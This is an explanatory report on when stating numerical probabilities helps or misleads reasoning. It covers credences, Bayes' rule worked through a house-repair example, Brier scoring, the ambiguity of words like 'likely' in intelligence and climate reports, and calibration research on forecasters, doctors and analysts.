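# When putting numerical probabilities on beliefs helps people reason and when it misleads them

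## What it means to put a number on a belief

People can hold uncertainty about whether something is true, or whether it will happen, as a feeling, a word or a number. Consider a couple who are renting a flat while their house is repaired. The builder has promised to finish by the end of June, and they must decide by the end of March whether to give up the flat from July. They may feel more or less confident in the promise and act on that feeling without putting it into words. They may tell a friend that the builder will "probably" finish on time, or they may say that there is a 60% chance. Psychologists, statisticians, philosophers and intelligence analysts have argued for decades over whether the number improves on the feeling and the word. The answer depends largely on where the couple got their 60% and what they do with it.

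Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence. It runs from 0, when a person is certain that a claim is false, to 1, when the person is certain that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of somebody who is 80% confident and so has a credence of 0.8. People have credences even if they don't put numbers on them, and one traditional way to find the number is to ask about bets. If the couple would pay up to £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the builder finishes in time, their credence that the builder will do so is about 0.6.

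The method has known faults. Someone who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price and still trust the builder. There may also be no single price. The couple might buy the ticket at £50, sell it only at £70, and have no settled view in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) links this possibility to imprecise probabilities. In that case, some of the precision of their 60% comes from the act of answering rather than from a belief they already held.

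A stated probability is a number that a person attaches to a claim by judgement, without a statistical procedure. The couple's 60% is a stated probability, whereas an insurer's figure for the chance that a man of seventy dies within the year is calculated from mortality records. The distinction is slightly blurred because people can use records to inform their judgement. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review of the psychological research, note that a probability may rest on a base rate (how often something happens in a comparable group of cases) or only on a feeling of confidence. If the couple say 60% because the builder finished six of his last ten jobs on time, they have still judged that this job resembles those ten.

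A probability word is an expression such as "likely" or "a fair chance" used in place of a number. Psychologists usually call these words "verbal probabilities", and Dhami and Mandel contrast them with numeric ones such as "75% chance". The rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* is one source of this report's question, instead uses "verbal probabilities" for numbers that people put into speech, which he contrasts with a wordless feeling of uncertainty. The couple's "60%" is a verbal probability in his sense but not in the psychologists' sense, so the phrase is best avoided.

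### Stating, calculating and acting

People arguing about the value of such numbers often treat three separate steps as one: turning a feeling into a number, calculating with that number, and acting on the result. Yudkowsky's essay opens with all three in one sentence, as a single practice that he does not always recommend. But each step can help or harm on its own. A person can say "60%" without calculating anything, or can calculate and use the answer to check the feeling rather than replace it.

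Stating the number may show the couple that they disagree, if one of them says 60% and the other 85%. But the number may also leave out something that affected how one of them feels, such as a hesitation in the builder's manner.

Calculating a probability can remind people of things they had forgotten, such as that the windows in a renovation have to arrive before the plasterer can start. But a bad guess can also make every later step of the calculation less accurate.

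For the last step, suppose that keeping the flat through July costs £1,500. If they give it up and the builder is late, a short let and storage will cost them £4,000. At a 40% chance of lateness, giving up the flat has an expected cost of 0.4 × £4,000 = £1,600, so keeping it is slightly cheaper. At a 30% chance, the expected cost falls to £1,200 and giving it up is cheaper. The calculation also gives the couple the break-even point, a 37.5% chance of lateness, which they could hardly have found from a feeling alone. But it can mislead them if they treat a £100 difference between two guesses as decisive and never ask whether the landlord would accept two weeks' notice instead. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, a book on uncertainty in foreign policy, similarly distinguishes assessing a probability from evaluating a decision. A decision also requires a list of the possible outcomes, the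 drawbacks and benefits of each, and some estimate of the value of waiting to learn more.

The separation matters because people who object to numbers often object to only one step. Some of the sceptics Friedman describes (and disagrees with), whom he calls agnostics, object to stating numbers because they think estimates about international politics are too unreliable to be useful. Others, whom he calls rejectionists, think the estimates do harm, partly because a figure can make an arbitrary opinion look rigorous. Their objection is largely to what people do with a figure once they have it. A long record of accurate forecasts would be a good reply to the agnostics but would not settle the matter with the rejectionists, since people may misuse accurate numbers too.

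### The rules for calculating

Four rules cover nearly all the arithmetic that people do with stated probabilities. P(A) means the probability of A, and P(A given B) means the probability of A assuming B is true. Suppose the couple think the windows have an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the builder has a 70% chance of finishing by June if the windows are on time and a 20% chance if they aren't.

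| Rule | Formula | The builder |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | A 60% chance of finishing by June leaves a 40% chance of not finishing |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Windows on time and house finished: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | House finished, with or without punctual windows: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 |
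| Bayes' theorem | P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ÷ P(B) | House finished, given no electrician by 1 May: 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.36 = 0.33 |

To apply Bayes' rule, the couple need two more judgements. They think there is a 20% chance that the electrician will not have started by 1 May if the builder is going to finish on time, and a 60% chance if he is going to be late. The total probability that the electrician will not have started by then is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. The cases where the builder still finishes on time make up 0.12 of this, or a third. So if the electrician has not started by 1 May, the couple should lower their probability of an on-time finish from 60% to about 33%.

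These rules all follow from a definition and the axioms that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. The axioms are that no probability is negative, that something certain has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two things that cannot both happen add up. The definition is that P(A given B) equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). The complement rule holds because finishing and not finishing cannot both happen and one of them must, so their probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) gives the conjunction rule. The rule of total probability splits an event into two parts that cannot both happen and adds their probabilities. Bayes' theorem comes from writing P(A and B) as both P(A given B) times P(B) and P(B given A) times P(A), then dividing by P(B).

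The probability that the windows come on time and the house is finished on time is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, where 0.7 is the probability of finishing on time if the windows have come on time. A common mistake is to use 0.6, the overall probability of finishing on time, which gives 0.48. That is too low because the house is more likely to be finished on time when the windows come on time. Multiplying the overall probabilities is right only when neither event affects the probability of the other.

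The rules have two limits. First, Bayes' theorem only relates numbers that a person holds at one time. To conclude that the couple should move to 33% once May arrives without an electrician, we need a further principle, which philosophers call conditionalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, most Bayesians accept it as one of their two core norms, the other being that credences should obey the axioms. Second, *Interpretations of Probability* points out that the axioms do not supply the starting numbers, except for certainties and impossibilities. If 80% was an unreasonable figure for the windows, correct arithmetic will not fix it.

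### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a couple gives their house a 60% chance of being finished by the end of June, and it isn't. That one result can't show whether their forecast was wrong or they were unlucky, but a score over many forecasts can help. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

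Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the US Weather Bureau, where the worry was that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 0.6 and she states a probability of q. Her expected score is 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q², which simplifies to 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². This is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.6, her actual credence. If the score used the plain gap instead, she would expect 0.48 from an honest 60% and only 0.40 from announcing 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating her confidence. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if reporting one's actual credence always gives a better expected score than any other report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation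 and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the search for such scores back to Brier.

Brier's formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. He illustrated it with ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% each time, which would have scored 0.42. On the 0-to-1 scale those scores are about 0.10 and 0.21. Ten forecasts are very few, but the comparison shows that the score can detect when forecasters give higher chances of rain on the occasions when rain is coming, as these forecasters did.

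The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. A forecaster who is 100% sure and wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel report that two public forecasting sites use different scores, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic. They also warn that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so choosing between them partly means deciding which mistakes matter.

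### The probability of something that happens once

The builder will finish this house only once, so there is no run of identical jobs in which to count how many finish on time. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they treat it as belonging to groups or to individuals. On the frequency reading, probability belongs to groups and is the proportion of cases in a long run in which something happens. Richard von Mises, who held a strict version of this view, concluded that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning. The couple's job also falls into many groups at once (this builder's jobs, repairs in this town, work begun in winter), and the proportion finished on time may differ between them. On the degree-of-belief reading, 60% measures how strongly the couple expect the builder to finish on time, given what they know, so a single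 event poses no special difficulty.

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show the appeal of treating probability as a degree of belief. Before he flips it, people happily give heads a 50–50 chance. After he flips it, peeks and covers it, most people hesitate and grudgingly repeat "50–50", though no randomness remains, only their ignorance. The title echoes a slogan of the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti. He denied that probabilities are properties of things, as mass is, but kept them as coherent degrees of belief, as Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*.

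People can score forecasts without settling this dispute, because the formula uses only the stated probability and the outcome. On the belief reading, the Brier score measures how far a belief was from the truth. For the frequency reading, Spiegelhalter suggests a group that always exists, the occasions when the same forecaster gives the same probability. If the couple are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen, about 60% of the things they call 60% likely will happen, even if the forecasts concern one builder, one election and many other events that will never happen twice.

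## What words such as "likely" leave open

If the couple tell a friend that the builder will "probably" finish on time, the friend has to guess how confident they are. He may think they mean 60%, or he may think they mean 90% and book a van for 1 July. The simplest argument for stating a number is that the friend no longer has to guess.

A much more serious misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Cuban exiles backed by the CIA tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. Before approving the plan, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate it. They concluded in their report that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". As Friedman recounts, Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant this as a warning, the way a C on a test means "fair" work. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that he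 had read it that way. But the commandant of the Marine Corps, David Shoup, took it to mean that the plan should work, and supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. After the invasion failed, he complained that they "had just sat there nodding".

Fifteen years later Gray told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten, and that he still regretted not insisting on figures. Because the 30% is a recollection, Gray's knowledge of how the invasion ended may have influenced it. A number might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara understood that the plan would probably fail and supported it anyway, because he thought the United States would get no better opportunity to remove Castro. But Kennedy could hardly have mistaken the report for an endorsement if it had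 included the 30% figure.

### Poets and mathematicians

The CIA had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 its Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay in which he argued for a fixed vocabulary. A few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This worried him more than the planner's misreading, because the members had agreed on the phrase with different odds in mind.

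Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings. They first tried to attach a number to each of eleven phrases, but gave up because their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. They then started with the numbers and settled on five levels, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers, which ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

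Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general impression, and one of them accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer kept to the definitions. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He didn't quite keep to the definitions himself. His table puts "probably not" at about 30%, and he accepts "unlikely" as a synonym, but his note to readers explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

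A CIA officer reviewing Friedman's book judged that the poets won the argument for the rest of the century. Official word scales spread only after the intelligence agencies adopted common standards in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), in 2015. It requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of seven terms, the first based mostly on "likely" and the second on "probable". Analysts who also rate their confidence in the evidence must do so in a separate sentence.

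The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a seven-word scale of its own. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, reproduced it before testing it on readers. The three scales line up only roughly:

| ODNI | Kent's nearest term | IPCC's nearest term |
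|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% | Virtually certain, above 99% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | none | Very likely, above 90% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% | Likely, above 66% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, below 33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | none | Very unlikely, below 10% |
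| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Exceptionally unlikely, below 1% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" in an American intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report. Kent's table has no word for 15%. ODNI's scale has no such gap, but an analyst must use the same word for a 57% chance as for a 78% chance, which loses some accuracy even if every reader knows the scale. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls for an updated scale that customers find more useful and analysts find easier to apply.

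### How far readers differ

One person may use "likely" for a wide range of probabilities, and someone else may use it for a different range. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues published a way to measure this vagueness. People rate how well a word fits various probabilities, and their ratings form a curve called a membership function, which is 0 where the word doesn't fit at all and 1 where it fits perfectly. One person's curve for "likely" might start at 0 for a 40% chance, reach 1 at 75%, and fall again by 95%, where the person would rather say "almost certain". Such curves are usually broad. Dhami and Mandel report that "possible" covered 63 percentage points for some physicians, and that the average curve for "reasonable doubt", on which criminal verdicts depend, was about 40 points wide.

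The average meanings people give these words look more orderly than individual interpretations. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiled 20 studies of 52 expressions, mostly with students, medical workers and science writers. The average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly between studies, though "possible" was an exception. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. Mosteller and Youtz concluded that the words might be regular enough to codify, as Kent had wanted.

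A later meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), is less encouraging. It pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated averages for 35 expressions. The averages were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", but for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. Some of this variation may come from mixing medical, financial and neutral settings, since people read the same word differently in different contexts. According to Dhami and Mandel, for instance, patients take a probability word to mean a greater risk than their doctors do.

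Stable averages wouldn't help Kennedy or the couple's friend in any case. If half of all readers took "likely" to mean 50% and the other half took it to mean 90%, every large study would find an average of about 70%, though no reader took the word to mean that. Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment in which individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark that appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement in intelligence work on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

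### Readers who had the definitions

Publishing a scale should narrow these differences if people use it. Budescu and colleagues tested this with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one saying that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, and gave a best, lowest and highest estimate of the probability the authors intended. One group saw only the sentences. A second also saw the IPCC's definitions and could reopen them at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

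Having the definitions available made little difference. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, but only 6% of the people who could consult this definition gave a range wholly above 90%, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. That is a strict test, because a single low answer fails it. But a quarter of all the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, far below the IPCC's threshold. The volunteers erred towards the middle of the scale, reading high probabilities as lower than the IPCC meant and low ones as higher.

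The double negatives in some of the "unlikely" sentences may have confused people, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word. The volunteers' opinions about climate change had no consistent relation to how they read the words, so those opinions don't explain the result either.

A larger study repeated the finding outside the United States. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people placed the IPCC's statements closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Defining the words did not make readers interpret them as intended, at least when the definitions were in a separate table.

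An organisation could instead choose definitions that match what people already mean. Budescu reports an attempt that set the boundaries from Americans' everyday use of four words, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That is a clear improvement, but most readers still give the words a different meaning from the official one.

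### What a word adds to a probability

These experiments treat a probability word as an imprecise number, but people also use such words to direct a listener's attention to one outcome, which psychologists call directionality. "There is a chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, while "it is doubtful" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) stresses that direction is separate from the level of probability, since "a small chance" is positive but low and "not quite sure" is negative but can be high. It cites an earlier experiment by Teigen and Brun in which people advised a patient to try a treatment if a cure was "possible" but not if it was "uncertain", even though the two phrases conveyed about the same probability.

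Directionality also helps explain the Bay of Pigs. Kent noticed that an analyst who writes "improbable" about an important event with a 30% chance will probably sound more negative than he intends. Gray also meant 30%, but he chose a positive phrase, "a fair chance", which sounded more hopeful than he intended. Neither phrase would have given Kennedy a neutral account of the odds.

Listeners can sometimes infer from a speaker's wording which way a forecast has moved, which they can't do from "30%" alone. Teigen and colleagues describe a study in which people more often called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had just fallen from 50%, and preferred a phrase such as "a small chance" if it had risen from 10%. But speakers can choose wording to protect themselves. Dhami and Mandel report that when an improbable event happens, a forecaster who said there was "a small chance" loses less credibility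 than one who called it "doubtful". Politeness can also distort the message. People who wanted to spare a friend's feelings about a 50% chance of losing money on shares were more inclined to call it "a small probability" than people who only wanted to inform him. Someone who says "50%" has less freedom to soften the message, and others can check the figure later with a Brier score.

The vagueness of a word can be informative too. If the couple say "probably", their friend can tell they haven't worked out a precise figure, whereas "62%" would suggest that they had. Budescu and colleagues explain that the IPCC chose words partly because its scientists disagreed and couldn't always specify where their uncertainty came from. But they suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the scientists' own opinions do, in which case the word exaggerates the uncertainty. A range such as "60–80%"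 shows the imprecision more exactly. Dhami and Mandel found, though, that some people treat the top of a range as the correct value and others base their decision on the bottom.

### Two advisers who agree

Suppose the builder and his plasterer both tell the couple that the house will "likely" be ready by the end of June. The couple may well conclude that it is very likely. If both men had said "60%", the couple would probably have stayed at 60%. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people tended to average numerical forecasts but were more likely to treat verbal ones as adding up, ending closer to certainty than either adviser. The researchers tested several explanations and found strong evidence for none, according to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*.

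Teigen and colleagues suspected that directionality mattered, meaning whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or to it not happening. They asked 597 people in Britain and Ireland how likely a share price was to rise, first after one analyst's forecast and then after a second analyst had repeated it. Some participants read that there was "a chance" of a rise, which people put at about 42% on average. Others read that a rise was "not completely certain", which people put at about 52%. Estimates rose when the second analyst repeated "a chance" and fell when the second analyst repeated "not completely certain". If only the level of probability mattered, hearing "a chance" twice should not have raised estimates, because the phrase stands for less than 50%. Repeating a number also raised estimates, even when the number was only 30–40%, but by less than repeating the positive phrases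 did.

Whether the couple should become more confident depends on where the two men got their information. Suppose the couple would have put the chance at 50% before hearing from either man, and each man has separate evidence that would justify 60% on its own. Each man's evidence is then 1.5 times as probable if the house will be ready as if it won't. If the two pieces of evidence are also independent given either outcome, together they are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as probable if the house will be ready, and Bayes' theorem gives a chance of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 60%, which is too low. But if both men are only repeating what the window supplier told them, the second forecast adds no information and 60% is right.

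Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice if advisors have shared or separate evidence. Participants estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning after hearing from two scouts, who had either both watched the whole pair or watched one player each. Participants moved further towards certainty when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should, whether the forecasts were in words or numbers. But words generally moved them further than numbers did, so the wording had an effect beyond what the evidence justified.

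### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Most people prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers. Psychologists call this the preference paradox. Speakers find words easier and less committing, while listeners have to act on what they hear. Dhami and Mandel add that the preference varies with the stakes. For example, physicians are less inclined to use words when a drug's side effects are severe.

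Speakers often defend using words instead of numerical probabilities on the grounds that some listeners are bad with numbers. The evidence Dhami and Mandel review gives this argument little support. People with weak mathematical skills are also worse at telling probability words apart, and precise numbers don't seem to harm their performance.

Ido Erev and Brent Cohen gave a stronger defence of words in a 1990 paper on the paradox. They found that decision makers did equally well with words and numbers. If so, listeners' preference for numbers doesn't show that they would choose better with them. Numbers have a clearer advantage when people have to combine several probabilities. In research that Dhami and Mandel describe, people averaged and multiplied probabilities less accurately when given words instead of exact numbers, and more of them admitted to guessing.

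### Giving both

Speakers can also give the word and the number together, which partly helped in an experiment by Budescu and colleagues. When a range appeared beside each word in the sentence, the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" dropped from 33% to 17%, still above the official limit of 10%, and the median reading of "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%. Volunteers who saw narrower ranges than the official ones also gave narrower estimates of what the authors meant. This suggests writers can use the width of a range to show how precise their judgement is.

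In the international study, the same change brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions and made the words' meanings more consistent across languages. Dhami and Mandel report that agreement with the IPCC scale rose from 28% to 54%. Printing the range in the sentence thus works much better than putting it in a separate table, but nearly half of the readings still disagreed with a definition printed in the same sentence. Many people seem to rely on what the word already means to them.

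Putting an exact number beside the word doesn't entirely solve this. Dhami and Mandel report that after a wrong forecast, people who had said "unlikely, 20%" lost more credibility than people who had put the 20% first. In research on the side effects of cancer treatment, people shown both a word such as "common" and an exact frequency expected more side effects than people shown only the frequency.

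## Whether stated probabilities match how often events happen

A friend who hears "60%" from the couple learns what they think about the builder. Whether he should rely on the figure depends on their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often things happen over the long run. If only 40% of the events they rate at 60% happen, he should trust the figure less, however carefully they arrived at it.

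In their review of the early research, *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips describe two ways to be badly calibrated. A person is overconfident if their 80% claims come true only 70% of the time, and underconfident if those claims come true 95% of the time. Below 50%, overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too low. For example, someone who gives 10% to things that happen 30% of the time is too confident that they won't happen.

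A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. They lack resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the cases in which an event happens from those in which it doesn't.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to read both qualities off the Brier score. Sort the forecasts into groups, one for each stated probability. Then:

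Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends on the events, not the forecaster.

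The formula comes from splitting the average squared gap into two parts. Within a group, the average squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcomes is (f − s)² + s(1 − s), where s is the share of events that happened. Averaged over all the groups, the first part is the reliability and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has sorted the events. This remaining uncertainty equals the original uncertainty minus the resolution.

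Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster says 30% every day. A second says 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them, and says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15 of them. A third divides the days the same way as the second but says 100% instead of 90% and 0% instead of 10%.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
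| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The resolution of 0.12 comes from (50 × 0.6² + 150 × 0.2²) ÷ 200, because the wetter group lies 60 points above the base rate and the drier group 20 points below it. Exaggeration adds only 0.01 to the Brier score here, so knowing something about the weather affects the score far more than getting the numbers exactly right. Under the logarithmic score, the same exaggeration would bring an infinite penalty, because the forecaster who claims certainty is wrong 20 times.

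Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution. A forecaster might sort the days just as well but reverse her probabilities, saying 10% on the 50 wetter days and 90% on the rest. Her Brier score would be a poor 0.73, but anyone who kept a record of her forecasts could swap the two probabilities and get 0.09. Nobody can do that for the forecaster who says 30% every day, because her forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

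### Quiz questions

Much of the early research used general-knowledge questions, which researchers can score immediately. In a typical question, a person chooses whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the answer is right. In 1973 Hazard and Peterson gave 50 such questions to 40 members of the armed forces at the US Defense Intelligence School and found substantial overconfidence. Lichtenstein found the same with 19 employees of her research institute, as did Phillips and Wright with British undergraduates and different questions.

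How overconfident people are depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder tests, but not by enough. They were overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. To check that they hadn't created the pattern by sorting the questions afterwards, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave a hard test and an easy test to two new groups, and found the same pattern.

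In two nearly impossible tasks, people's confidence had essentially no connection with their accuracy. People who tried to tell European children's drawings from Asian children's were right 53% of the time, and people who predicted from a chart whether a share would rise were right 47% of the time. Expertise alone didn't improve calibration either. Psychology graduate students answered 76% of questions correctly in both psychology and general knowledge, and were no better calibrated in psychology.

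People do even worse when they give a range for an unknown quantity. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside the range in 20% to 50% of cases instead of 2%. A builder who is "98% sure" that a job will cost between £20,000 and £25,000 may also be giving too narrow a range.

The reviewers themselves pointed out a weakness in these results. The experimenter chooses the questions and may choose too many that mislead people, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Nobody can be well calibrated on a test full of those. When Fischhoff and Beyth instead asked 150 Israeli students about 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, the students' 1,921 estimates closely matched how often the outcomes occurred. The students had no training and no expertise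 in foreign affairs. The reviewers could not explain the result and wondered whether the ability was peculiar to Israelis. After further research, the 1981 edition of the review, *The State of the Art to 1980*, still concludes that overconfidence appears in most tasks and grows with their difficulty.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and bridge players

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. In one quarter of the data, which closely resembled the rest, the stated chance of rain for the period just ahead differed from the actual frequency by an average of 3 percentage points, over more than 16,800 forecasts. For the most distant period, the difference was 5 points.

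Weather forecasters were not always so well calibrated. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 predictions and overestimated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was a natural form of hedging, since the public is more forgiving when predicted rain doesn't come than when it rains unexpectedly. Murphy attributed the later improvement partly to years of practice with probabilities. He also noted that the later figures came from the forecasters' daily work, whereas some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

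Doctors may have a similar reason to err in one direction. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of their 1981 study) describes physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they took account of how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered and appeared to use base rates correctly. They may have reasoned well about which patients were likelier to be ill and still chosen numbers that were too high. If they did so because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, they were letting the harm of a mistake raise their probability estimates. That harm should affect the decision to order an X-ray instead, and it can justify ordering one even when the chance of pneumonia is only 5%.

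Doctors also have less reason than forecasters to revisit their estimates. Mandel and Barnes (2014) point out in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that a physician whose patient recovers is unlikely to ask whether the original estimate was right.

Bridge players learn within minutes whether a prediction was right. One side commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and in 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the chance that it would succeed. Expert players were very well calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. The experts had played many hands, each of which had ended in a clear success or failure.

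### Analysts who were too cautious

Intelligence analysts don't get such quick or clear feedback, but Mandel and Barnes found that they did not resemble the people in the quiz experiments. The researchers scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit that covered the Middle East. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, and experts on the region established what had happened.

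The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. Murphy's decomposition splits this into 0.016 for reliability, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.240 for uncertainty. Someone who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones removed about three quarters of the uncertainty. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they rarely gave probabilities near 50%.

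The analysts erred mostly by being too cautious, placing their probabilities on average about 8 points too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes tried correcting this afterwards by moving the forecasts further from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This reduced the typical calibration error from about 13 points to under 5. They had tuned the correction on the same forecasts, though, so it would probably help less with new ones. An analyst who adopted it would also have to call many things certain, and being wrong about any of them would bring an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

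The sample left out two kinds of forecast that might have done worse. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, often because the analyst had defined the event too loosely. Another group used words such as "could" or "might" and had no number assigned. The Brier score was still very good when Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts, rising to 0.090 when they gave partial credit for unclear outcomes and to 0.097 when they treated every "could" and "might" as 50%.

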